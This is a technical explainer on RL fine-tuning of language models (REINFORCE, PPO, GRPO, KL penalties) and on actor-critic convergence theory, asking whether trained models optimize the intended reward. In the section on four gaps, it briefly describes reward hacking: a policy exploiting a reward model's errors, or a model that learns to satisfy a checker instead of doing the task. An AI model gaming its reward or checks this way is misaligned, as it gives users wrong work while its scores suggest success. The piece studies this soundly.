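# What actor-critic instability implies about whether RL-trained language models optimize the intended reward

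## What does it mean for a trained language model to optimize a reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward for the result, and is adjusted to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Developers of language models first pretrain a model to predict text from a very large corpus, usually follow this with supervised training on example answers, and then use RL to raise the model's score on some reward. For chat behaviour, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests.

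The reward is a poor guide to a finished model's behaviour if the training algorithm stopped far from the best achievable policy or optimized some other function along the way. This matters because people often treat the model as an optimizer of that reward and predict its behaviour from what the reward favours. There is some reason to worry, because several of the algorithms in use are actor-critic methods or descend from them. Actor-critic methods train two networks at the same time, each learning from the other's output, and they had a reputation for unstable training before they were used on language models.

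### The language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the sampling software draws one. In RL terms, the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state, $s_t$, and the next token is the action. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that turns a state into probabilities for actions, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The product of the token probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. So the model is also a policy over complete responses, and it is usually easier to think of it this way.

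*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) gives the usual formal version. Each new state is the old state with one token appended, so the environment adds no randomness. Every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score $r(x,y)$ for the whole response. A model may write two thousand tokens of algebra and receive only a 0 or 1, with no indication of which line made the answer right or wrong. Many of the methods below are ways to divide credit for that score sensibly among the tokens.

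### The policy gradient

The quantity to raise is the expected reward. For one prompt it is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change. Calculus supplies the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and therefore

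$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself produces, so we can estimate it by sampling some responses and scoring them. REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, does this and then shifts the parameters to make each response more likely in proportion to its score. Because $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, the same update reaches every token in the response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the token-level derivation.

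Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so $\sum_y b\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. But it does make the estimate of that update much less noisy. The natural choice for $b$ is the policy's expected reward. The difference between the reward and this baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than expected.

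The rest of this section uses the example of a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. Before RL, the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The expected reward is 0.40, so the advantages are −0.40 for A, +0.60 for B and +1.60 for C. The policy has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). The gradient of expected reward with respect to each score is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.28 for A, +0.12 for B and +0.16 for C. C's advantage is nearly three times B's, but its gradient is only a third larger because the policy produces C half as often. For any fixed reward, C's gradient approaches zero as its probability does.

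### Critics, PPO and GRPO

A single token's advantage is measured against the value of the state before it, $V(s_t)$, which is the average reward the policy earns when it continues from that point in the text. Since the reward arrives only at the end, the advantage of any token before the last is the change in value it causes, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. If a model halfway through a problem solves it 30% of the time, and 80% of the time after writing one more line, that line has an advantage of 0.5.

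The true values are unknown, so actor-critic methods learn to estimate them. The policy is the actor, and the critic is a second network, usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number per token instead of next-token probabilities. The critic learns by minimizing the squared error between its prediction and the reward the response eventually received. Some implementations include the critic's own predictions for later tokens in its training targets, which is called bootstrapping.

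Critic errors matter more in the value predicted after a token than in the value predicted before it. If the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, an error in $V(s_t)$ does not change the average update, because it depends only on what came before the token and drops out like the constant $b$. If the advantage is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ does not drop out, because $s_{t+1}$ includes the token being judged, so the critic's mistake becomes part of what the policy learns. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, a weighted mixture of such estimates controlled by a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and only the error in $V(s_t)$ remains. Lower settings reduce noise but rely more on the critic.

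The standard actor-critic method for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for simulated robots and video games. Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. After the first step the data are slightly off-policy, meaning that they come from an older policy than the one under training. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ of new to old token probability, and maximizes the average over tokens of

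$$L_t=\begin{cases}A_t\cdot\min(\rho_t,\;1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t\ge 0,\\ A_t\cdot\max(\rho_t,\;1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t<0,\end{cases}$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. The ceiling and the floor on the ratio are the clip. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the batch was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the updates push it up until it reaches 0.12, and from there the formula is flat and its gradient is zero. With a negative advantage the push stops at 0.08. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further in the favoured direction. A token that has drifted the wrong way still feels the full correction, and updates to other tokens can carry any token past the limit.

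The clip was originally meant to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty. The average was negative because of one task, on which the version without either scored far below a random policy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clip and drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons: a critic is typically about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing cost to match, and a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

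$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here "better than expected" means better than the rest of the group. In the three-response example, B's advantage is about +1.73 in a group of A, A, A and B, but about −1.73 in a group of B, C, C and C. If all the responses in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and made a single update per batch, so the ratio was 1 at each update and clipping had no effect. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice.

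### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reward is seldom the whole objective. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, and developers want to keep the abilities that the model already has. So training often subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The penalized objective is

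$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $\lambda$ (many papers write $\beta$) setting the price of departure. PPO implementations usually fold the penalty into the reward token by token, while GRPO in its original form adds it to the objective directly.

Unusually for machine learning, the best possible answer to this problem has an exact formula:

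$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\log Z$, and put that into the objective. The reference model cancels and leaves

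$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, the reward-optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this identity, which also shows that any policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, so a policy's distance from optimal is well defined here.

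For the example with $\lambda=0.5$, the factors are $e^0=1$, $e^2\approx7.39$ and $e^4\approx54.6$. Multiplied by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 they give 0.70, 1.48 and 5.46, and dividing by the total of 7.64 gives about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. Expected reward has gone from 0.40 to 1.62. Other values of $\lambda$ give other optima:

| λ | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference |
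|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A policy with a higher reward is not always closer to the optimum of the penalized objective. With $\lambda=0.5$, a policy that always answers C earns the full reward of 2, but it scores only 0.85 after the penalty, compared with 1.02 for the optimal policy. Whether a policy is suboptimal therefore depends on the objective used to judge it.

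The target can also move during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If the reward stays fixed, each replacement multiplies the target by another factor of $e^{r/\lambda}$, so two rounds at $\lambda=0.5$, each solved exactly, produce the same policy as one round at $\lambda=0.25$. The quoted penalty coefficient then understates how far the policy can move from its starting point.

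### Training without the penalty

Training on checkable answers often omits the penalty. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes turn it off entirely. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), two papers on training with GRPO, both include the penalty in their stated objective but set its coefficient to zero.

With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. In the example, that means answering C every time, as in the last row of the table. When a checker returns only 0 or 1, there are usually many correct responses, and they all tie for the highest reward. If B and C both passed in the example and A failed, it would be optimal to always answer B, always answer C, or mix the two in any proportion. Dymetman points out that these infinitely many policies all have the same expected reward, so the objective in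 plain policy-gradient training doesn't favor any one of them.

Even a tiny penalty would break the tie. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the reward-optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which is the fully correct policy closest to where the model began. In the altered example, that policy is two thirds B and one third C. Setting the penalty to exactly zero removes this preference. Which correct answers the trained model favours, in what style and with how much variety, then depends on the starting point, the step size and chance in sampling, even if training reaches the maximum reward. So there is no single optimum for the model to find in this setting, and something other than the reward must determine part of its behaviour.

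### Four things that can come apart

The phrase "the model optimizes its reward" conflates four things. The *intended reward* is the score a response would get if it were judged exactly as the developers want. The *training reward* is the score the training run computes. The *effective objective* is the function whose gradient the updates follow on average. The fourth is the policy the run produces.

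The specification gap is the difference between the intended reward and the training reward. Suppose C earned its 2 only because the reward model overrates confident prose, and a careful human would have given it 0. The intended reward of a policy is then its probability of answering B. Going down the table, the training reward climbs from 0.40 to 2.00, while the intended reward rises from 0.20 to 0.27, then falls to 0.19 and finally to 0. This is reward hacking, and it happens even though the optimizer is working correctly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version, in which the damage grows as the reward model's errors get larger and as the penalty gets weaker.

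The objective that training effectively optimizes can differ from the expected reward. Policy gradient updates are derived to increase expected reward, but practical algorithms alter them by clipping, using an imperfect critic, or dividing by a standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows the effect of this division when rewards are 0 or 1. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt, REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the average of $p$ over prompts, while an idealized GRPO does so on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both functions increase with $p$, so a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt perfectly is optimal for either. Davis and Recht compare debating the two objectives to debating which of two standard loss functions is better for classification, which is fair if the policy can reach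 that optimum and there is no KL penalty. If a model cannot answer every prompt correctly, it has to trade some prompts against others, and the two objectives can favor different trade-offs. With a KL penalty, the rescaling also changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty.

An optimization gap is the difference between the policy that training reaches and the best policy under the effective objective. Gradient methods can stall at or near stationary points, where the average update is zero, even if the policy there is poor. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with one prompt on which the reference model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. REINFORCE is run with exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise and critic error. The expected reward rises at every step, but the probability of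 the optimal responses falls until it is exponentially small. The gradient nearly vanishes (as it would for C in the example if C were rare enough), and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty to the original model does not prevent this. The construction is a worst case and does not establish how often real training runs behave this way, but it shows that a steadily rising reward curve does not imply that the policy is approaching the optimum. On real models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

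Users experience the total gap between the intended reward and the policy that training produces. This total is not simply the sum of the three gaps, because one error can offset another.

None of this shows what goal, if any, the model has. A high score describes the policy's behaviour on a particular set of prompts, whereas saying that the model has reward as its goal is a claim about what produces that behaviour and what would happen if circumstances changed. In every formula above, the reward is a multiplier on a gradient. It need not appear in the model's input, and the model need not represent it. One model might get sums right because it adds correctly, and another because it predicts what the checker will accept. Their scores are identical while the checker is sound, but diverge if it develops a bug. Near-perfect optimization would therefore not tell us which kind of model we had,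 and poor optimization would not rule out either kind.

An optimizer artifact is a feature of the trained policy that comes from the training procedure rather than the training reward. A model whose training stopped early falls short of the optimum, but that alone is not an interesting artifact, because what the model did learn may still reflect the reward. The stronger claim is that clipping, critic error, stale data or a stalled gradient has changed the model's behaviour, so that another algorithm would have produced a recognizably different model from the same reward. Actor-critic theory contains proofs of convergence under some conditions and examples of divergence under others, and language-model training has its own documented failures. The question is whether this evidence gives us reason to think that the trained policy is, to an important degree, an optimizer artifact.

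## When is an actor-critic method guaranteed to converge, and to what?

In actor-critic training, the critic's target changes whenever the policy changes, and the critic's estimates determine how the policy changes. Convergence proofs handle this mutual dependence by having one of the two learn much faster than the other. They show that, under several conditions, the policy approaches a point where its average update is zero. If the critic is inaccurate, that point may not be a maximum of expected reward, and even with a perfect critic, the policy there can be poor.

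### Two speeds of learning

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, studied the general problem of running two noisy updates at once when each depends on the other's current value. Write $w$ for the critic's parameters and $\theta$ for the actor's. At step $t$,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\beta_t\,[\,g(\theta_t,w_t)+\text{noise}\,],\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t\,[\,f(\theta_t,w_t)+\text{noise}\,].$$

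Here $g$ and $f$ are the average updates, the noise averages to zero, and $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ are the step sizes of critic and actor. (In this section $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The standard conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\sum_t\beta_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t(\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2)<\infty,\qquad \alpha_t/\beta_t\to 0.$$

The plain sums are infinite, so the parameters can travel any distance and a bad starting point cannot keep them from moving far enough. The accumulated noise dies out because the sums of squares are finite. The last condition creates the two timescales. Steps of $\beta_t=t^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_t=1/t$ meet all the conditions. At update 100,000, the critic's step is 0.001 and the actor's is 0.00001. An old error in the critic takes roughly 1,000 updates to fade, and in that time the actor moves about a hundredth as far as a single step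 of size 1 along $f$ would take it. This fraction keeps shrinking as training continues.

With $\theta$ fixed, small noisy steps along $g$ behave like the smooth differential equation $dw/dt=g(\theta,w)$. The argument assumes that for every $\theta$ this equation has one resting point, $w^*(\theta)$, that attracts $w$ from anywhere, and that $w^*$ varies continuously with $\theta$. In the real algorithm $\theta$ does change, but more and more slowly relative to the critic's $w$, so the gap between $w_t$ and $w^*(\theta_t)$ goes to zero. The actor therefore follows $d\theta/dt=f(\theta,w^*(\theta))$, an equation in $\theta$ alone. If that equation has an attracting resting point, $\theta$ converges to it and $w$ converges to the value of $w^*$ there.

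*Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) gives actor-critic methods as an example in which the joint equation is unstable when both parts learn at the same speed but becomes stable once the fast part is fast enough. A small system shows how this can happen. Let $d\theta/dt=2\theta+3w$ and $dw/dt=k(-\theta-w)$, where $k$ is the relative speed of $w$. With $w$ held at zero, $\theta$ grows exponentially. When $w$ adjusts much faster than $\theta$, it stays close to $-\theta$, so the first equation becomes approximately $d\theta/dt=-\theta$ and both variables decay to zero. The system diverges at $k=1$ and converges for any $k$ above 2.

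*The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) formulates the algorithm so that the critic updates faster than the actor. The result resembles policy iteration, which fully evaluates a policy, improves it, and then evaluates it again.

The convergence proofs require the actor and critic to learn at different speeds, but either can be the faster one. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) made the actor faster, reversing the usual order. The policy then stays close to the best response to the critic's current value estimates, while the slow critic behaves as in value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best one-step estimate. They proved that this method also converges, and it did about as well as the usual order on test problems with up to 10,000 states.

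Their theorem is stronger than most in this area because it guarantees convergence to a policy whose value is within any chosen distance of the optimum. The extra strength comes from how the algorithm stores and updates the policy. The policy is a table with a separate softmax score for every action in every state, and the algorithm updates every entry a fixed share of the time. Each update uses the action's estimated advantage without multiplying it by the probability that the policy takes the action. In the previous section's three-response example, this rule would raise C's score by 1.60, compared with 0.16 under the policy gradient. Language-model training cannot use this method, since it samples from the policy and there are far too many possible responses to store in a table.

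### A linear example

Most of what can go wrong already happens with one number for the actor and one for the critic. Let the expected reward be $J(\theta)=\theta-\theta^2/2$. Its gradient is $1-\theta$ and its maximum is at $\theta=1$. The critic's job is to track that gradient, but it has a constant bias $b$:

$$w\leftarrow w+\beta\,(1-\theta+b-w),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha w,$$

where both updates use the old values and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The pair can rest only where $w=0$ and $\theta=1+b$. Measured from that point, each update multiplies the pair of deviations by a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues are

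$$1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\pm\tfrac12\sqrt{\beta(\beta-4\alpha)}.$$

If $\beta>4\alpha$, both are real numbers between 0 and 1 and the pair settles without oscillating. If $\beta<4\alpha$, they are complex with squared magnitude $1-\beta(1-\alpha)$, so the pair spirals inwards when $\alpha<1$ and outwards when $\alpha>1$. The table shows three runs from $\theta=w=0$ with $\beta=0.5$ and $b=0.3$.

| Actor step α | θ after 6 updates | after 12 | after 24 | limit |
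|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 1.2 | 2.01 | 3.47 | −2.25 | none |

Separating the timescales removes the oscillation but slows convergence. After 24 updates, the run that overshot is closer to its limit than the smooth run is. Separation also does not reduce the bias. Both converging runs end at 1.30, where the expected reward is 0.455 instead of the achievable 0.5. In general, a bias of $b$ lowers the expected reward by $b^2/2$, whatever the step sizes.

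Vidyasagar states the usual convergence conditions for such linear systems. The fast variable must converge when the slow one is held fixed, and the slow variable must converge when the fast one is always at its equilibrium for the slow one's current value. The example meets both conditions, and neither depends on the critic's bias, $b$. A run can therefore converge smoothly to the wrong point, while with $b=0$ and $\alpha=1.2$ the run never converges even though the critic is unbiased. The stability of a run is thus not evidence about whether its critic is biased.

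### What Konda and Tsitsiklis proved

In the example, the critic estimated the gradient directly. Real critics estimate values, and they have far fewer parameters than there are states, so some error looks unavoidable. Konda and Tsitsiklis found in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* that much of that error is harmless if the critic has the right form.

They consider a critic that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. (They minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which changes only the signs.) The policy gradient is the average of $Q(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the states and actions that the policy visits. Each component of the gradient is an inner product (a weighted sum of products) between $Q$ and one of the policy's score functions, which are the components of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, one for each actor parameter. Any part of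 $Q$ at right angles to all the score functions contributes nothing to the gradient, so the critic needs only the projection of $Q$ onto the space they span. This space has no more dimensions than the actor has parameters.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy has a single parameter, $q$, the probability of not answering A, and always divides $q$ between B and C in the reference model's ratio of two to one. The expected reward is then $q\,(\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot2)=\tfrac43q$, with slope 4/3. A critic that values A at 0 and both B and C at 4/3 is wrong about B and C, but it implies the correct slope because the policy cannot change the ratio of B to C. A critic that has to give A and B the same value, fitted to the reference model's responses, values both at 0.22 and C at 2. Its value for C is exactly right, but it is less useful to the actor because it implies a slope of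 0.59.

A critic has compatible features if its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed functions of state and action (its features), and if those functions can reproduce every score function of the current policy. Since the score functions change with $\theta$, the features must change too. Besides this, Konda and Tsitsiklis assume the following:

- The policy gives every action a positive probability, and its score functions are bounded and vary smoothly with $\theta$.
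- Under every policy the process keeps returning to a common state, at a rate that does not depend on the policy. They call the general version of this "one of the most restrictive of our assumptions".
- The critic's features stay clearly distinct from one another for all $\theta$, so that its weights are well determined.
- The step sizes satisfy conditions like those above, with the actor's shrinking faster by a definite margin. The actor's step also shrinks when the critic's weights are large.

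Their main theorem covers two ways of training the critic. If the critic learns from the rewards that actually follow (TD(1)), then with probability 1 the lower limit of the gradient's size is zero. If the critic bootstraps, the lower limit is below any chosen $\varepsilon$, provided that the critic's own predictions have little enough weight in its targets. A lower limit of zero means that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, but it can grow in between, and $\theta$ need not settle at a single point. The theorem therefore guarantees at most that the method keeps coming close to stationary points, which include saddle points and minima as well as maxima.

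The setting is closer to language models than it may look. Konda and Tsitsiklis remark that episodes with a fixed start and a random end need only minor changes, and a response to a prompt is such an episode. A language-model critic outputs $V(s)$ rather than $Q(s,a)$, but the chosen token fully determines the next state, so the value after a token is that token's $Q$. However, the guarantee also requires compatible features. A critic would need enough features to reproduce billions of score functions, and would have to recompute those features after every actor update. The critics in use output a weighted sum of thousands of learned features, and nothing in their training makes those features match the actor.

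### What critic error does to the destination

Without compatible features, the average actor update is $\nabla J(\theta)+e(\theta)$, where $e(\theta)$ is the error from the critic. The actor's parameters settle where this sum is zero.

One guarantee applies when the gradient error $e$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$. The true gradient where the policy settles is then at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy ends in a neighbourhood of a stationary point, as in the theorem for bootstrapping critics. How close this is to the maximum depends on the shape of $J$. If $J$ curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least $m$, a gradient below $\varepsilon$ puts the policy within $\varepsilon/m$ of the maximum. (In the linear example, $m=1$ and the distance was exactly $b$.) If $J$ has a plateau, the gradient there is small even when the policy is far from the maximum.

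The other way to describe the points a method converges to is by the objective they maximize. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the reversed method to critics that cannot represent every value function, and describes the points it converges to as local maxima of a perturbed version of the average reward. The linear example fits this description exactly, since its updates climb $J(\theta)+b\theta$ to its maximum. In the previous section's terms, $J(\theta)+b\theta$ is the effective objective, and the optimizer has no optimization gap with respect to it.

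With many parameters, the error $e$ need not be the gradient of any function. For example, an error that always pushes at right angles to the policy's displacement from some point would carry the policy round in circles wherever $J$ is flat. Because no function increases all the way round a circle, training would then have no effective objective in the strict sense, only an average update and the points where that update is zero.

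A convergence proof may not require accurate estimates. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that lowers an action's value according to how unpredictable its returns are. The paper proves almost-sure convergence provided that the estimates of unpredictability stay within bounds, which the algorithm enforces by truncating them. The estimates do not have to approach the true variance, so the algorithm would also converge with bad estimates, to a policy suited to them.

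### How fast, and what was new in 2026

The theorems so far concern the limit of infinitely many updates. Finite-time results bound how many samples an algorithm needs to bring an error below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and Panda and Bhatnagar collect several. For the usual two-timescale method, Wu and colleagues obtained a bound that grows as $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$, ignoring logarithms. For methods in which actor and critic learn on the same timescale, two groups obtained bounds that grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by about 316 with two timescales and by 100 with one. The bound for the reversed method comes arbitrarily close to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

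So timescale separation makes the bounds worse, even though the earlier argument depended on it. As Panda and Bhatnagar point out, the single-timescale analyses bound an error averaged over the run but do not prove that the parameters stay bounded or that individual runs converge. All of these results are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to predict which method will be faster on a given problem. In Panda and Bhatnagar's tests on three small control tasks, the reversed method outperformed the usual one, though on two of them by less than the reported error margins.

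Borkar's original proof assumed that the parameters stay bounded and that the noise is independent from one step to the next. Work published in 2026 removes these assumptions one at a time. Vidyasagar derives boundedness from stability conditions on the underlying equations and also improves the best earlier bound for the plain algorithm, under which the mean squared error fell as $t^{-2/3}$. Under the new bound, it falls almost as fast as $1/t$. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes a thousand times as many updates at the old rate and little more than a hundred times as many at the new one. The proof also allows noise that does not average to zero, as long as this bias fades. A permanent bias such as $b$ would move the resting point, so convergence to the original one could not be guaranteed.

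*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves boundedness and convergence under Markovian noise, in which each sample depends on the one before, as when a program moves through an environment step by step. The proof does not use projection, which pulls parameters back whenever they leave a fixed region. Because the actor's current size may not bound the critic's, the proof compares the critic's size with the largest value the actor has had so far. It assumes that the actor's equation has a single resting point that attracts solutions from every starting point, which excludes any problem with several local optima. The paper applies the theorem to a method for estimating values from off-policy data, not to an actor-critic method.

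The advance matters less for language models than for robotics. Tokens within a response depend on each other, but training usually draws many prompts independently and samples a fresh response to each, so the noise in one batch depends little on the noise in the previous one, given the current weights.

A guarantee about averages can hold even if an occasional run is disastrous. In *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2026) prove that in a single run, with high probability, the actor's parameters stay within a certain distance of the optimum from some update $n_0$ onward. With their recommended step sizes, one part of this distance shrinks as $n_0^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many updates. Their theorem also includes a term proportional to the square root of the critic's approximation error, which does not shrink with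 time, and the rate in their abstract omits it.

The result assumes that expected reward is strongly concave in the actor's parameters, meaning that it has a single peak and curves downward everywhere at no less than some minimum rate. In the paper's experiments, the measured distance to the optimum falls steadily on three simple tasks. But there is no formula for the true optimum on these tasks, so the paper estimates it by running the same algorithm for a long time and averaging the results. Applied to the linear example, that procedure would measure the distance to 1.3 and show excellent convergence.

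### A stationary point can be a poor policy

If the critic is perfect and the gradient is exact, gradient ascent with small enough steps eventually reaches the global optimum for a softmax policy stored as a table, provided that the distribution of starting states covers every state. The three-response example shows why this holds for a single prompt.

Each response's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The policy cannot settle on B permanently, because C earns more. To settle there, B's score would have to keep rising forever, and it rises only while the expected reward is below B's reward of 1. The expected reward is $1-p_A+p_C$, so A would have to stay more likely than C. But A's score always falls, since A earns less than the average, and C's always rises. Eventually C becomes more likely than A, the expected reward passes 1, and B's score starts to fall.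 There is no comparable guarantee for neural networks, where raising one response's score also changes others and the policy can sit at a local maximum.

Even with a tabular policy, convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose that A has almost no probability, C has probability $p$, and B has the rest. The exact gradient then increases the log odds of C against B at the rate $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ starts at a small value $p_0$, the number of updates until C reaches one half is roughly $1/(2p_0)$ divided by the step size. With a step size of 1, that is about 500 updates if $p_0$ is one in a thousand, and about 500,000 if it is one in a million. For nearly all of that time, the expected reward is indistinguishable from 1 and the gradient is indistinguishable from zero.

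Even a short passage of text can have a probability of one in a million. A particular sequence of ten tokens, each with probability 1/4, has about that chance, and every further such token divides it by four. The waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the improbable passage. The wait can be long even when the optimal response is common at first, because training itself can make it rare, as in the worst case that Huang and colleagues constructed.

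Sampling makes things worse in practice. An exact gradient includes C's contribution at every step, however small, but a run that samples 64 responses per update will draw a one-in-a-million response only about once every 15,600 updates. Until then, the samples provide no evidence that any response is better than B.

### The assumptions against language-model practice

The convergence proofs require step sizes that keep shrinking forever, but not too fast. Language-model runs usually hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, or lower it on a schedule that ends with the run. With a constant rate, the parameters keep fluctuating around a resting point instead of converging. In the linear example with a perfect, instantaneous critic, an actor step size of 0.01 and noise of size 1 in each update, $\theta$ fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is tolerable near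 a broad maximum.

**Separated timescales.** Developers often give the critic a learning rate a few times larger than the actor's. A fixed ratio does not meet the condition that $\alpha_t/\beta_t$ go to zero, but it can still be enough, as the linear example shows. The critical value in that example was 4, but we can't infer a value for a transformer from it. This condition does not apply to GRPO, which has no critic. The rest of this list does, except where it concerns critics.

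Nearly all language-model training uses Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. This enlarges small gradients and shrinks large ones, so the nominal learning rates don't determine how fast the actor and critic move relative to each other. The rescaling doesn't move the stationary points when gradients are exact, but it can when they are noisy, because a rare large gradient also increases the number it is divided by and so has less influence on the average update. Adam can also speed up escape from a plateau, which weakens the waiting-time calculation above. It does so only when the small gradient is distinguishable from the noise, and it cannot amplify the contribution of a response that was never sampled.

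The two-timescale argument requires the critic to have a single equilibrium for each $\theta$. A neural critic has many weight settings that produce the same predictions, and it may also have poor local minima. The argument might still hold if restated in terms of predictions, but the theorems above do not do this for networks of realistic size. Bootstrapping can also make the value estimates diverge. The guarantee that the actor stays near the optimum depends on concavity, and a language model's expected reward is not concave in its weights.

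**Exploration and boundedness.** Language-model training comes closer to meeting these conditions than the others. Responses end at a maximum length and new ones start from fresh prompts, so a run can't get stuck in one part of the state space. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, unless the sampling software cuts off the unlikely ones. The parameters stay bounded in any finite run without numerical failure. This is weaker than what the theorems require, and less useful, because the bound may be far from any good policy.

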